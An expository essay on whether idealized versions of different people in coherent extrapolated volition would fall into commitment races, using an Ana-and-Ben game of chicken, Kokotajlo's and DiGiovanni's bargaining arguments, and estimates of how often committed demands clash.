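# Commitment races among idealized versions of different people

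## What idealizing many people involves, and what a commitment race is

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very powerful AI should do, assuming people know how to give it a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment theorist, published it in 2004. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, then act on the wishes that these improved versions of people share, rather than on a list of values written by its programmers.

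A commitment race is a problem in bargaining theory that arises when each party to a dispute gains by binding itself to a demand before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. If the demands turn out to be incompatible, all the parties may lose what they were bargaining over.

Idealizing many people could lead to a commitment race because the procedure may contain many good reasoners who want different things and can predict one another's thinking. If they can also bind themselves to a choice, they may race to commit first, and may then reach a joint verdict that none of them wanted.

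### From one person to many

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, had weighed more arguments and understood themselves better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that Yudkowsky and others edited until 2023, gives the standard illustration. A friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, so a sensible helper brings that. The helper has taken a model of the friend's mind, corrected its belief about what is in the refrigerator, and worked out what the friend would ask for instead.

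Yudkowsky describes three directions in which a mind can be extrapolated. The first is knowing more. The second is considering more arguments. For example, a man who wants revenge on the Capulet family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is knowing oneself better, together with having some self-control. Someone might campaign to outlaw green shoes and believe they are acting out of pure goodness. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind.

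How much modeling this takes depends on how far the extrapolation goes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) envisioned a model of each person's mind detailed enough to predict the effects of new knowledge, a year of thinking, or another fifty years of growing up. He expected the AI to approximate this and to track how reliable the result was. He used "spread" for unpredictability in what the person would want, "muddle" for self-contradiction, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The level of detail also matters for races, though Yudkowsky does not discuss them. A model that reasons step by step as an improved Ana would reason contains a party that could make a demand, whereas a forecast that about 80% of humanity would endorse some proposition does not. Here, "idealized party" means the idealized version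 of one actual person, as it appears in the procedure.

The improvements listed in Arbital's definition include a better ability to modify oneself. A person who can rewrite their own motives can become someone who will never accept less than a given share. Idealization is meant to make people better judges of what they want, but it may also let them bind themselves, a consequence Arbital does not draw.

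CEV extends idealization from one person to many by looking for overlap. The AI acts to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would want the same things. Nearly everyone would presumably object to a machine turning them into paperclips, so the AI prevents that. People might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI leaves toppings alone. Arbital also gives an example in which the helper has to do something: two people ask for juice, and the helper can carry only one kind. The helper looks for a kind both like. If there isn't one, it picks a kind that one of them likes and the other can tolerate. A coin flip or something similar settles who gets their way, and neither person can influence the coin.

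None of this is ready to build. Arbital itself calls CEV far too difficult a target for a first attempt at advanced AI. *Position* (2026) objects that the standard of correctness is still what humanity would want, so nobody can check anything until someone has solved the whole problem of extrapolation. Both points bear on whether anyone will ever run such a procedure, but a specification still has to define how the parts fit together, which may involve bargaining.

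### Three ways to reach a joint verdict

An extrapolation procedure is the whole computation that idealizes people and turns the results into one verdict. It can combine the idealized parties by comparing them, letting them negotiate or vote, or idealizing them together as a society.

The simplest approach is comparison, in which the AI idealizes each person separately and keeps what the results agree on. Yudkowsky wanted strong and settled wishes to weigh more than weak and confused ones, so that a muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a firm preference of 10%. He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing something about. *CEV-inspired models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more mechanical version. It represents each person's wishes as a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score. The AI rescales each function so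 that the best result it could deliver for that person counts as 1 and the worst as 0, and then adds the functions up. The parties never deal with one another under comparison, so they can't bargain in the ordinary sense, but they may be able to do something close to it. A commenter on the post pointed out that anyone who expects this kind of analysis has an incentive to change their own utility function beforehand, flattening it at the ends so that it rises more steeply around the amount they expect to receive.

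In a negotiation, the idealized parties or their delegates make offers or vote. Writers on CEV usually cite Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each delegate has limited influence and can use much of it on the decisions it cares about most. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for a similar process on a small scale, which today's language models can be given. It tells the model to list everyone involved in a situation and simulate what they would agree to under idealized conditions, as though all of them were in the room. The prompt also sets mutual benefit as the aim, which limits what the simulated bargainers can do to each other. Without such an instruction, idealized parties could use any tactic that real negotiators use, including threats.

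Under joint idealization, the AI extrapolates people in each other's company. The 2004 definition asks the AI to find what we would wish if we "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell. People interact, so leaving interaction out would make the extrapolation less accurate, and he thought that some of the forces that make people kinder are social. But people who grow up together also make promises, form alliances and learn who backs down. Joint idealization therefore leaves room for bargaining throughout the process, while the parties' values are still forming. This is an inference from the design; Yudkowsky mentions only that the procedure might judge some social influences not worth extrapolating.

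His own proposal combines two of these routes. People grow up together, and the AI then keeps what coheres. Arbital's short definition keeps the test for agreement but omits growing up together. A designer who says only "we will use CEV" has not specified whether the idealized people interact.

Keeping the idealized people apart may not be enough. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses a bargaining model for agents who do no explicit bargaining, partly because the solution to a bargaining problem can serve as a focal point for agents who each reason about what the others will do. Two idealized people in separate computations could be in much the same position if each can work out how the other thinks.

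### Ana, Ben and a hundred units

Suppose a procedure has idealized two people, Ana and Ben, and 100 units remain to be divided between them. The units represent whatever part of the future both want but cannot both have. Each wants as many units as possible and, for simplicity, neither cares how the other fares. Each can either stand firm, by demanding 70 units, or yield.

| | Ben yields | Ben stands firm |
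|---|---|---|
| Ana yields | Ana 50, Ben 50 | Ana 30, Ben 70 |
| Ana stands firm | Ana 70, Ben 30 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

This is a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If Ana expects Ben to yield, standing firm gets her 70 instead of 50. If she expects him to stand firm, yielding gets her 30 instead of nothing. Ben faces the same choices and payoffs. Each does best by standing firm while the other yields, and both do worst if both stand firm. In the other three outcomes they divide the full 100 between them, so they disagree only about who gets more.

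In the bottom right cell, the parties have committed to demands that no outcome can satisfy together. Bargaining theory treats such cases in much the same way. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) analyses a model in which incompatible committed demands destroy the surplus for the current period, but the players can try again in the next. A procedure that runs once has no next period, so the zeros would be final. The demand of 70 is only an illustration, and it is modest compared with the one-period version of Pei's model, in which any player who commits demands the entire surplus.

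The disagreement point is what the parties receive if they fail to agree. Physics determines it for drivers, but the designer of an extrapolation procedure chooses it by specifying what the AI does, or what the parties must assume it will do, if they don't reach an agreement. The zeros in the table describe a procedure that leaves the hundred units unused.

A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), the most common kind that an agent makes alone and without conditions is an action that is hard to reverse. For an idealized party, it could also be a change to its own values or to how it makes decisions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier work on conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player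 does better by betraying the other no matter what the other does, mutual cooperation becomes stable if each commits to cooperate on condition that the other does too. This requires the players to reveal their commitments, or their source code, to each other.

Now suppose Ana visibly commits to demanding 70 while Ben is still free. Ben can take 30 or nothing, so he takes 30. If he had committed to 70 before learning of her commitment, and she had seen his in time, he would have gotten the 70. Each of them gets 40 units more by committing first than by coming second, so each has a reason to hurry. If both hurry and neither sees the other's commitment in time, both get nothing.

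Kokotajlo (2019) described this situation in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment. He compared it to the game of chicken, where a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but disaster follows if both drivers do so at the same moment. His claim was about consequentialists, by which he meant agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their present options came about. Such an agent threatens whenever it expects the victim to give in, and gives in to threats that it finds credible. Kokotajlo called his claims vague and weakly held, though a year later he added that he thought the problem was among the most important to think about. Whether idealized humans would behave like these consequentialists is a separate question.

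Who comes first in a commitment race depends on logical order, meaning who takes whose decision as fixed when reasoning, and not on clock time. *The Commitment Races problem* explains that agents learn about each other on their own subjective timelines, and that each has to adapt to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. Suppose a computer runs Ana's idealization on Monday and Ben's on Tuesday. If Ana works out on Monday that Ben is going to demand 70 whatever she does, she takes his decision as already fixed and settles for 30. Ben has then come first, even though his idealization runs a day later. A designer who controls only the running order therefore does not control the logical order.

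An agent can also try to avoid coming second by being updateless, which means keeping to the policy that looked best before it learned certain information. Suppose Ben knows nothing about Ana and judges that his best policy is to demand 70 in all circumstances. He then learns that she has bound herself to demanding 70. An ordinary agent would now accept the remaining 30, but an updateless Ben still demands 70, and both get nothing. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once, and he thinks consequentialist agents have strong incentives to do it early.

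The rule in *CEV-inspired models* gives a partial answer to how much of this carries over to comparison. If Ana and Ben both value every unit equally, their rescaled scores add up to 1 for every division, and the rule has to break a tie. Suppose Ana changes herself so that 70 units satisfy her fully and more would add nothing. Each unit up to 70 now adds 1/70 to her score and takes only 1/100 from Ben's, so the highest total gives her exactly 70. But if Ben learns of this before the AI adds up the scores, he can change himself to be fully satisfied by 69. His units then count for slightly more than hers, and he gets 69 to her 31. Here each does better by waiting to see what the other has done, which is the reverse of a race, and no units are wasted. They still have an incentive to tamper with themselves. The example shows that the way of combining people can change the game they are in, but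 it covers only one rule and two people, which is too little to conclude that comparison is safe in general.

### What the designer has to settle

The designer of an extrapolation procedure, unlike two drivers caught in a game, writes the rules. The designer can ask beforehand whether people idealized in the proposed way would race at all, how often their demands would clash, and how much harm a clash would do. If the danger looks real, the designer has to decide in what order the AI idealizes people, whether it idealizes them separately or together, what each party may learn about the others, and when each may start to bind itself. The specification also needs a rule for what happens when the parties do not agree, and perhaps a way to limit the loss once they have committed to incompatible demands.

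Very little existing work helps with this exact task. Four web searches and three searches of a preprint archive in 2026 found no text that connects commitment races to extrapolated volition, though they could easily have missed a discussion in a comment thread. Dozens of later posts and comments link to Kokotajlo's post, the latest from May 2026, and none of their titles mentions extrapolated volition. Each subject is still active on its own. For instance, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) studies how players in a variant of chicken can commit to a replacement game that leaves every one of them better off, whatever they believe about how the original would have gone, but it covers players in general rather than idealized versions of particular people. The closest text on extrapolated volition is an Arbital passage that describes a check on the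 idealized population's verdict. In it, the AI deletes any worry about the check from the idealized people, so that their anticipation of it cannot influence the result. The passage does not discuss what they might do in anticipation of one another.

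## Decide whether the idealized people would race

An extrapolation procedure may not contain a race, and then its designer can skip most of the precautions against one. A race needs four conditions, and if one is missing, nobody gains by hurrying. The first is that the parties want different things and no outcome gives all of them everything they want. The second is that they can bind themselves. The third is that some of them will adjust to a commitment once they learn of it. The fourth is that a party is worse off if it finds out what the others have done before it decides. This list is a reconstruction from writing about bargaining between AIs, which is not about idealized humans, so the effect of idealization on each condition has to be inferred.

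### What idealization does to the conditions

For idealized people to race, they have to disagree about which efficient outcome to aim for, where "efficient" means that nobody can get more unless somebody else gets less. Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, explains in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that players in chicken have this disagreement, whereas conditional commitments can solve a prisoner's dilemma because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Greater ability helps players carry out a plan they both like, but DiGiovanni sees no guarantee that it helps them choose between plans when each likes a different one.

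Idealizing Ana and Ben could shrink their conflict. They might find that they had only disagreed about a fact, or they might come to care more about each other. But knowing more won't resolve a disagreement that wasn't based on ignorance, and unselfish people can have such disagreements too. If Ana wants distant galaxies left untouched and Ben wants them full of happy people, neither of them is greedy, but they still have 100 units to divide.

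Idealization almost certainly increases people's power to bind themselves, because people who can rewrite their own motives can remove any that would make them relent. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) also counts handing one's decisions to a successor as a commitment. Commitments can be conditional. In one of his examples, a bargainer demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half.

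It is harder to say whether idealized people would adjust to one another's commitments. Ana gains nothing by binding herself to 70 if Ben would refuse 30 regardless. Better foresight lets Ben notice her commitment sooner, which favors giving way, but it also lets him see that a habit of giving way encourages others to make such commitments. Whether he gives way may depend as much on his character as on his intelligence.

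Foresight probably also makes it riskier to learn first. If Ben could find out what Ana had done without affecting her, he would usually want to. But looking could hurt him if she can tell that he looked and concludes that he is the sort of person who will accommodate her. People who can follow each other's reasoning in detail are more able to draw that conclusion.

Idealized people might also dislike bullying. Someone who has thought for a long time about what threats do to a society may not want units won that way, and there would be little risk of a race in a procedure made up of such people. But a person who would never extort anyone may still make a commitment in self-defense if she suspects that others would, and some of the worst outcomes in the literature begin with defensive commitments.

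### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo calls the consequentialists in *The Commitment Races problem* bullies and cowards because they so readily make threats and give in to them. In daily life, reputation limits this behavior. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money if doing so means losing it every day. Reputation matters less when the stakes are very high or when there are few later encounters for it to affect. An extrapolation procedure that runs once and settles a large part of the future meets both conditions, although reputation might still give some protection to a party that deals with millions of others in front of an audience.

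Without reputation to restrain them, each idealized person wants to commit first. That means committing before thinking very much, since each learns what the others have committed to by thinking about them. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game by taking the larger share of a pot or passing to let the pot grow. They do best together if they keep passing, but each has a reason to stop just before the other does. Similarly, agents benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner.

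Some of these hasty commitments will be incompatible. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which is the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gotten. When they meet many years later, each finds that the other is a bully by its own definition, and they end up in all-out war. For Ana and Ben, who value every unit equally, both solutions give 50 each, but the solutions can differ when one party values each additional unit less than the last. Neither AI wanted to exploit anyone, which makes this example more worrying for idealized humans than one about extortion.

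In the post, Kokotajlo considers the objection that agents this capable would see the disaster coming and choose a better commitment. He replies that they are under pressure to commit before they are that wise, so when they commit they may be worse at this than their human critics. For idealized people, this means the order of the changes matters. A person is in the position he describes if she can rewrite her motives before she understands bargaining, but not if she gains the understanding first or gains both together.

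Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans today. Kokotajlo has several answers. An AI can acquire a lifelong resolve by changing its code, whereas the fictional Inigo Montoya acquired his only after his father was murdered, and an AI can more easily make its resolve credible. Some AI bullies may be hard to retaliate against, and concern for reputation may restrain them less. And humans do threaten and fight, especially where no authority governs them. The points about code and credibility also apply to idealized people who can modify themselves. Whether retaliation is possible depends on what powers the procedure gives them.

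The last objection is that an agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other arguments of that form and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not count on it. The objection is even less reassuring for an extrapolation procedure, because an AI must be competent at many things before it has any bargaining power, whereas an idealized person has a say in the verdict simply because the procedure includes them.

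Kokotajlo's argument establishes an incentive. It contains no model from which one could read off how often agents would act on the incentive.

### Refusing an unfair demand some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks that races occur only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems to have committed. He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose the sum is $10 and Yudkowsky, who is responding, thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer demands $6, Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. Committing earlier doesn't help the proposer, because Yudkowsky's probability of accepting depends only on the size of the demand.

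The same rule works for any demand. If the fair share is *f* and the other party demands a larger share *d*, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below *f*/*d*. When Ana demands 70 and Ben thinks 50 is fair, he accepts slightly less than 5/7 of the time, and about 29% of the time neither gets anything. Ana averages just under 50, almost exactly what she would have gotten by asking for half, while Ben averages about 21, compared with 30 if he always gave in. The policy is worth having if Ana foresees it and therefore asks for 50. If she has already bound herself to 70 without foreseeing it, Ben loses about 9 units on average by following it, and Ana does not gain them.

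In reply, Kokotajlo concedes that someone who refuses in this way isn't a consequentialist by his narrow definition, and that agents worthy of being called rational would probably cope. But he doubts that the agents people actually build will all be like that. The standard theories of rational choice tell an agent to respond as well as it can to whatever the other side is doing, and a young system might adopt that rule and be caught in a race before it learned better. Yudkowsky has said that he was describing properties a solution would need, and that there is a basic structural problem he does not know how to resolve.

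The same worry applies to people who are partway through idealization. Most humans don't begin as pure consequentialists, and Kokotajlo thinks this helps. They have an inherited and learned stubbornness about being exploited, so agents that expect this stubbornness have less reason to try to exploit them. If idealization removed it as an irrational prejudice without replacing it, people might become easier to exploit, which would make committing early more attractive.

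*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* raises a more general difficulty. Demanding a fair share and refusing unfair offers in proportion to their unfairness prevents clashes if nearly everyone does it, or if the other party chooses their policy in response to yours. Ben cannot be sure of either condition. He fixed his policy without letting it depend on Ana's demand, because he did not want her to exploit him. She may have reasoned the same way about him, in which case she never took his refusals into account. She could even apply his method to standards of fairness instead of demands, by committing to punish anyone whose standard is too far from hers. Ben would then have the same kind of reason to adopt her standard that he meant to give her to adopt his.

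They may also honestly disagree about what is fair. Ana might think she deserves 70 because the units matter more to her, or because she speaks for a tradition with more members. Ben would still treat her just as he would an extortionist, since his rule depends only on the gap between her demand and his own idea of a fair share.

Yudkowsky has another proposal that deals with honest disagreement more gently. Each party starts from the outcome it considers fair and then offers a series of concessions. Each concession leaves the party worse off than the one before, and the other party slightly worse off too. If the fair outcome is worth 100 to each, the next offers might be worth 98 to oneself and 99 to the other, then 96 and 98. Two parties with moderately different ideas of fairness can reach agreement through these concessions. They waste a little value, and neither profits from having started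 with a more selfish idea of fairness.

DiGiovanni objects that a party may decline to take part. Suppose Ana is confident that Ben will back down rather than risk losing everything. If she agrees to a procedure that makes disagreement less damaging, Ben has less to fear and may demand more, so she prefers to keep disagreement as damaging as it is. Ben could promise not to raise his demand if she takes part, but she would have to verify what he would have demanded if she had declined. An extrapolation procedure may have an advantage over rival AIs here, since whoever writes it can impose the series of concessions on everyone.

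### Why careful bargainers may still clash

Conditional commitments could let Ben avoid choosing between stubbornness and surrender, by binding him to a policy that takes Ana's policy into account, but they may not ensure that the two make compatible demands. In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni considers two bargainers who can make fully credible conditional commitments and for whom private information is not a problem. He examines three ways they might ensure that their demands are compatible and finds that none is guaranteed to work.

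Ben could read Ana's program, the procedure that will decide her demands, before he commits to his own. DiGiovanni imagines a trusted server that holds a copy, which Ben reads and then chooses a program that fits. But Ana may have written her program to demand more if Ben read it before he fixed his own. She would reason that someone who looks probably intends to adapt, and that someone who adapts will probably concede. Ben can foresee this. If he looks, he avoids a clash but probably gets a worse deal than he might get by staying ignorant and risking one.

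DiGiovanni gives no figures, but we can use those from the earlier game of chicken. Suppose Ben's looking always makes Ana demand 70, which leaves him with 30. He thinks that if he doesn't look, she will stand firm with probability *q*. Without looking, he then gets 70(1 − *q*) on average if he stands firm and 50 − 20*q* if he yields.

| Ben's credence that Ana stands firm | Stand firm without looking | Yield without looking | Look, then accept 30 |
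|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56 | 46 | 30 |
| 40% | 42 | 42 | 30 |
| 57% | 30 | 39 | 30 |
| 80% | 14 | 34 | 30 |

Standing firm blind beats looking if Ben's credence that Ana will stand firm is below 4/7, or about 57%. But looking never beats yielding blind in this game, so Ben stands firm only if his credence is below 2/5, where standing firm also beats yielding blind. If Ana and Ben each put the chance that the other stands firm at 30%, each expects 49 units from standing firm and 44 from yielding, so both stand firm and get nothing.

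The result depends heavily on how Ana reacts to being observed. Suppose Ben still thinks there is a 30% chance that she will stand firm anyway, but is unsure whether looking would make her stand firm if she would otherwise yield. Looking is then his best choice as long as he puts the chance of causing this change below about 32%. If he puts that chance at zero, looking is worth 58 units to him, well above what he can expect from choosing without looking. Whoever designs the procedure can influence this chance by deciding who can see whom, and when.

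Ben could instead commit blind but include a safety clause that lowers his demand if it is incompatible with Ana's. If both of them used such a program, they would both yield and get 50 each. But Ana would then have a reason to demand more from anyone whose program contains this clause, just as she did from anyone who looked. If she can read Ben's program and keeps demanding 70, she will get it, so Ben may leave the clause out. DiGiovanni notes that some more elaborate programs avoid this weakness by changing their behavior only if the other side has not raised its demands in response. They are among the ways to limit the damage from a clash.

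The last possibility is that Ana and Ben think so much alike that each can treat their own choice as settling the other's. If Ben is sure that Ana will do whatever he does, he is choosing between 50 for each and nothing for each, so he yields. DiGiovanni doubts this because it requires a shared decision procedure, the whole process that leads from a person's evidence to their choice, and not just a shared decision theory. Two people can use the same theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts where the ideal calculation is too long. They may also have different evidence when they commit.

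In the 2023 post, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because a wider range of opponents would accept a fair demand than an aggressive one, so a fair demand carries less risk. He does not claim that it is rational to risk such conflict, but he denies that ability alone guarantees a good outcome. His model also leaves out much of what an extrapolation procedure would contain, since it has only two bargainers at a time, no reputations, and no designer making choices on their behalf.

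### Whether updateless people escape

An updateless Ben seems to have no need to hurry, because whenever a decision comes up he can ask what a wiser version of his earlier self would have wanted to commit to. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that this would prevent one kind of mistake, insisting on one standard of fairness only because he hadn't thought of another. But he still has a reason to keep his demands independent of Ana's. If both are updateless, each disregards what they know about the other's demand, so they are back in a game of chicken in which they move at the same time. Each stands firm if their starting beliefs made the other seem likely enough to yield, and they may not have started with the same beliefs.

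Yudkowsky objects to the idea that updateless agents have to fear information. As he understands it, an updateless agent learns freely and responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. It would have a reason to stay ignorant only if another agent punished it for learning, and that agent ought to end up worse off for doing so.

Ana is an agent of this kind, since her instruction is to demand more from anyone who looks. Whether this hurts her depends on what Ben does after looking. If he accepts 30, she gains 20 units compared with an even split. If he accepts her demand slightly less than 5/7 of the time, she averages just under 50 and has no reason to penalize looking. An updateless Ben can therefore learn whatever he likes, provided Ana worked out his policy before choosing her own. If she committed first, or refused to think about him, he averages 21 units after looking,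 and about 29% of the time both get nothing. So Yudkowsky and his critics mostly disagree about whether capable reasoners would respond to one another's refusals. That depends on what those reasoners believe before they start, and nobody has shown that their beliefs would be compatible.

Making people more intelligent would not guarantee that they avoid a race. Intelligence helps people find agreements, but it also helps each of them find ways to tilt an agreement in their own favor, and the other person has become more intelligent too. Repeated encounters might eliminate agents who bet everything on their opponents yielding, but a procedure that runs once has no later rounds in which that could happen.

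As a compromise, the parties could stay updateless about what they observe but accept whatever they can work out by thinking. Nobody would then have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. But in an extrapolation procedure, the parties learn about each other almost entirely by thinking, so those who followed this rule would treat each other's commitments as settled facts and adapt to them. They would seldom clash with each other, but they would do badly against anyone who followed a different rule.

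### Whether idealized humans are alike enough

Ana and Ben have more in common than two AIs from different makers or different parts of the universe. They are both human, and if they are contemporaries, they have inherited many of the same ideas about fairness. The same computation also idealizes them both. If it gives everyone the same account of good reasoning, it may push them towards a shared decision procedure, which nothing does for unrelated AIs.

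They need not be identical for this to help. Suppose Ben thinks there is some probability *s* that Ana's choice will mirror his, and is certain that she will yield if it doesn't. Yielding gives him 50 either way. Standing firm gives him nothing if she mirrors him and 70 if she doesn't, for an average of 70(1 − *s*). He does better to yield once *s* exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If he thinks she might also stand firm when she isn't mirroring him, a lower *s* is enough. This assumes that Ben takes the link between their choices into account. Under some decision theories, he should ignore it because his choice does not cause hers.

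DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, in which agents can use their similarity to predict each other accurately only within their own cluster. Human disagreement about decision theory gives this some support, because people who have studied the subject for years still disagree about what it means to do well in its standard puzzles. If idealization preserves such differences, followers of one tradition might coordinate easily with each other but clash with followers of another. A designer could avoid this by giving everyone the same way of deciding, but the verdict would then depend partly on a choice the designer made for the idealized people.

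Their past behavior is a poor guide to which cluster they belong to. DiGiovanni points out that an agent's record comes mostly from more orderly situations with lower stakes than the one it now faces, and this is true of nearly everything Ana has done. Ben may know how she haggles over a car or settles a quarrel with her sister and still have little idea what she would commit to when a large part of the future depends on it.

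Concern for one another is another kind of likeness, and it weakens a race without requiring either person to predict the other. Suppose each person values a unit that goes to the other at a fraction *w* of a unit for themselves. The game remains chicken for any *w* below 1, since standing firm against someone who yields is still better than splitting evenly. But the highest credence that the other will stand firm at which standing firm still pays falls from 2/5 to (2/5)(1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*). If they care about each other half as much as about themselves, it falls from 40% to about 13%. Moderate goodwill would therefore prevent many races between people whose demands are selfish. It does less for someone who stands firm on principle, because that person may believe that yielding would be bad for everybody.

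Human societies give some grounds for hope. Kokotajlo observes that people are rather bad at handling threats but that society mostly functions anyway, partly because governments suppress things like kidnapping for ransom. Those institutions took a long time to develop and depend on someone with the power to enforce their rules. An extrapolation procedure would have to enforce rules itself, or let people grow up together long enough to work out norms before they can make irreversible commitments.

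### A checklist for a given procedure

Someone judging a specification can ask the following questions. The thresholds come from the Ana and Ben example and need recalculating for other stakes.

- What is left to fight over once the procedure has acted on the wishes that people share? If it leaves everything else alone, and this favors nobody in particular, there may be little reason to race.
- Does the computation contain parties that make choices, or only forecasts of what people would endorse? Forecasts cannot race unless they model people who do.
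- Can an idealized person change their own values or way of deciding, and do they gain that power before they understand bargaining? Having the power first is the dangerous order.
- If Ana binds herself, can Ben find out, and would he change his demand because of it? A specification that assumes he would refuse should explain what makes him refuse, and whether Ana knows it when she chooses.
- Can Ana tell that Ben has looked at her commitments or reasoned about them? If she can, and would demand more as a result, he has a reason to commit blind.
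- How likely does each person think it is that the others will stand firm? In the example, selfish people gamble on standing firm when they put this below 40%, and people who believe that the others think as they do need to be more confident still that the others will yield.
- Does the specification give people goodwill, a shared way of reasoning or a dislike of bullying, or does it only predict that they will acquire these? If it is a prediction, the designer needs evidence that people acquire them before they can bind themselves.

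## Estimate how often demands clash and what is lost

A race does no harm if somebody gives way in time, so the designer needs to know how often nobody would give way and how much would be lost. No one has measured this for idealized people. The estimates come from models, and small changes in a model can change the estimates a lot.

### Two people who choose at once

Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether to stand firm on 70 units without seeing what the other has done. Standing firm is the better choice only if the chance that the other person stands firm is below 40%, and at exactly 40% the two choices are equally good. So if each stands firm 40% of the time, neither can gain by choosing differently, which makes this an equilibrium. Both stand firm in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases. Each expects 42 units instead of the 50 from an even split, so together they lose an average of 16 units to clashes.

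This makes sense even if neither of them chooses at random. Ben may know exactly what he will do, and the 40% may only describe how unsure Ana is about what sort of person he is.

The loss grows quickly with the size of the demand. If the firm demand is *d* units and a person who yields to it gets the rest, each person stands firm in equilibrium with probability (*d* − 50)/50.

| Firm demand | Each stands firm | Both stand firm | Each expects |
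|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

The risk of a clash may not put people off the bolder demands. A bold demand leaves little for whoever yields to it, so the other person has less to lose by standing firm too.

The game also has two equilibria without waste, in which one person always stands firm and the other always yields. To reach either, Ana and Ben would need a way to determine who yields, and a procedure that treats them alike does not provide one.

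All these equilibria assume that each person correctly predicts how the other will behave. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, explain that a central reason to expect this is that people learn by playing many times, seeing what others do and adjusting until their beliefs settle. They add that this hardly justifies the assumption in early rounds. An extrapolation procedure that runs once has no later rounds in which people could learn. People might instead reason their way to an equilibrium, but they would need to know a good deal about one another's reasoning.

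If Ana's and Ben's beliefs about each other need not be correct, the clash rate could be anything. They are certain to clash if both put the chance that the other stands firm below 40%, and they cannot clash if both put it above 40%. If a fraction *r* of idealized people put it below 40%, and Ana's and Ben's beliefs are independent, they clash with probability *r*², which is 25% when *r* is one half. The 16% is therefore an illustration, and a designer who wants a forecast has to ask what idealized people would believe about each other.

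### Why both sides may overreach

In the game above, the size of the firm demand is fixed. Economists, starting with Thomas Schelling, have also studied what people demand when they can choose the amount. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows it to the seller. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

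Schelling then supposes that saying "cross my heart" binds the speaker absolutely. If the buyer and seller know each other's limits and hear each other immediately, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, and the house is sold. But if they bargain by letter, an offer binds its writer on signing and reaches the other side only later. Both may sign before hearing from the other, and then there is no sale. Schelling did not estimate how often this would happen. The danger comes from the delay between one side making a commitment and the other learning of it. Idealized people face the same danger if they can bind themselves before anyone else can work out that they have.

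Later models instead attribute the danger to doubt about whether a commitment will hold. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, when everyone knows each side's penalty for backing down, the models predict agreement, and commitment typically affects only who gets more. In 1982, Vincent Crawford published the first formal model that includes such doubt. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates it with one payoff rule changed. Two players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what they asked for and half of anything left over. If not, each privately learns their penalty for backing down, which is either zero or more than the whole prize. Each then holds out or accepts the other's offer.

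Let *q* be the probability that a player's cost is the high one. For every *q* between 0 and 1, Dutta finds an equilibrium in which the players make incompatible demands and lose everything with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of this. A player who demands a lot hopes to be stuck while the other is free to give way, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*). The danger is that both are stuck, which happens with probability *q*². When *q* is below one half, the first outcome is more likely than the second, which helps to explain why players still demand a lot when commitments are weak.

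In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen obtained a starker result. In their model, as Dutta describes it, when the players make incompatible demands, chance rather than choice determines whether each must hold out or back down, separately and with fixed probabilities. Under these rules, both players demand everything.

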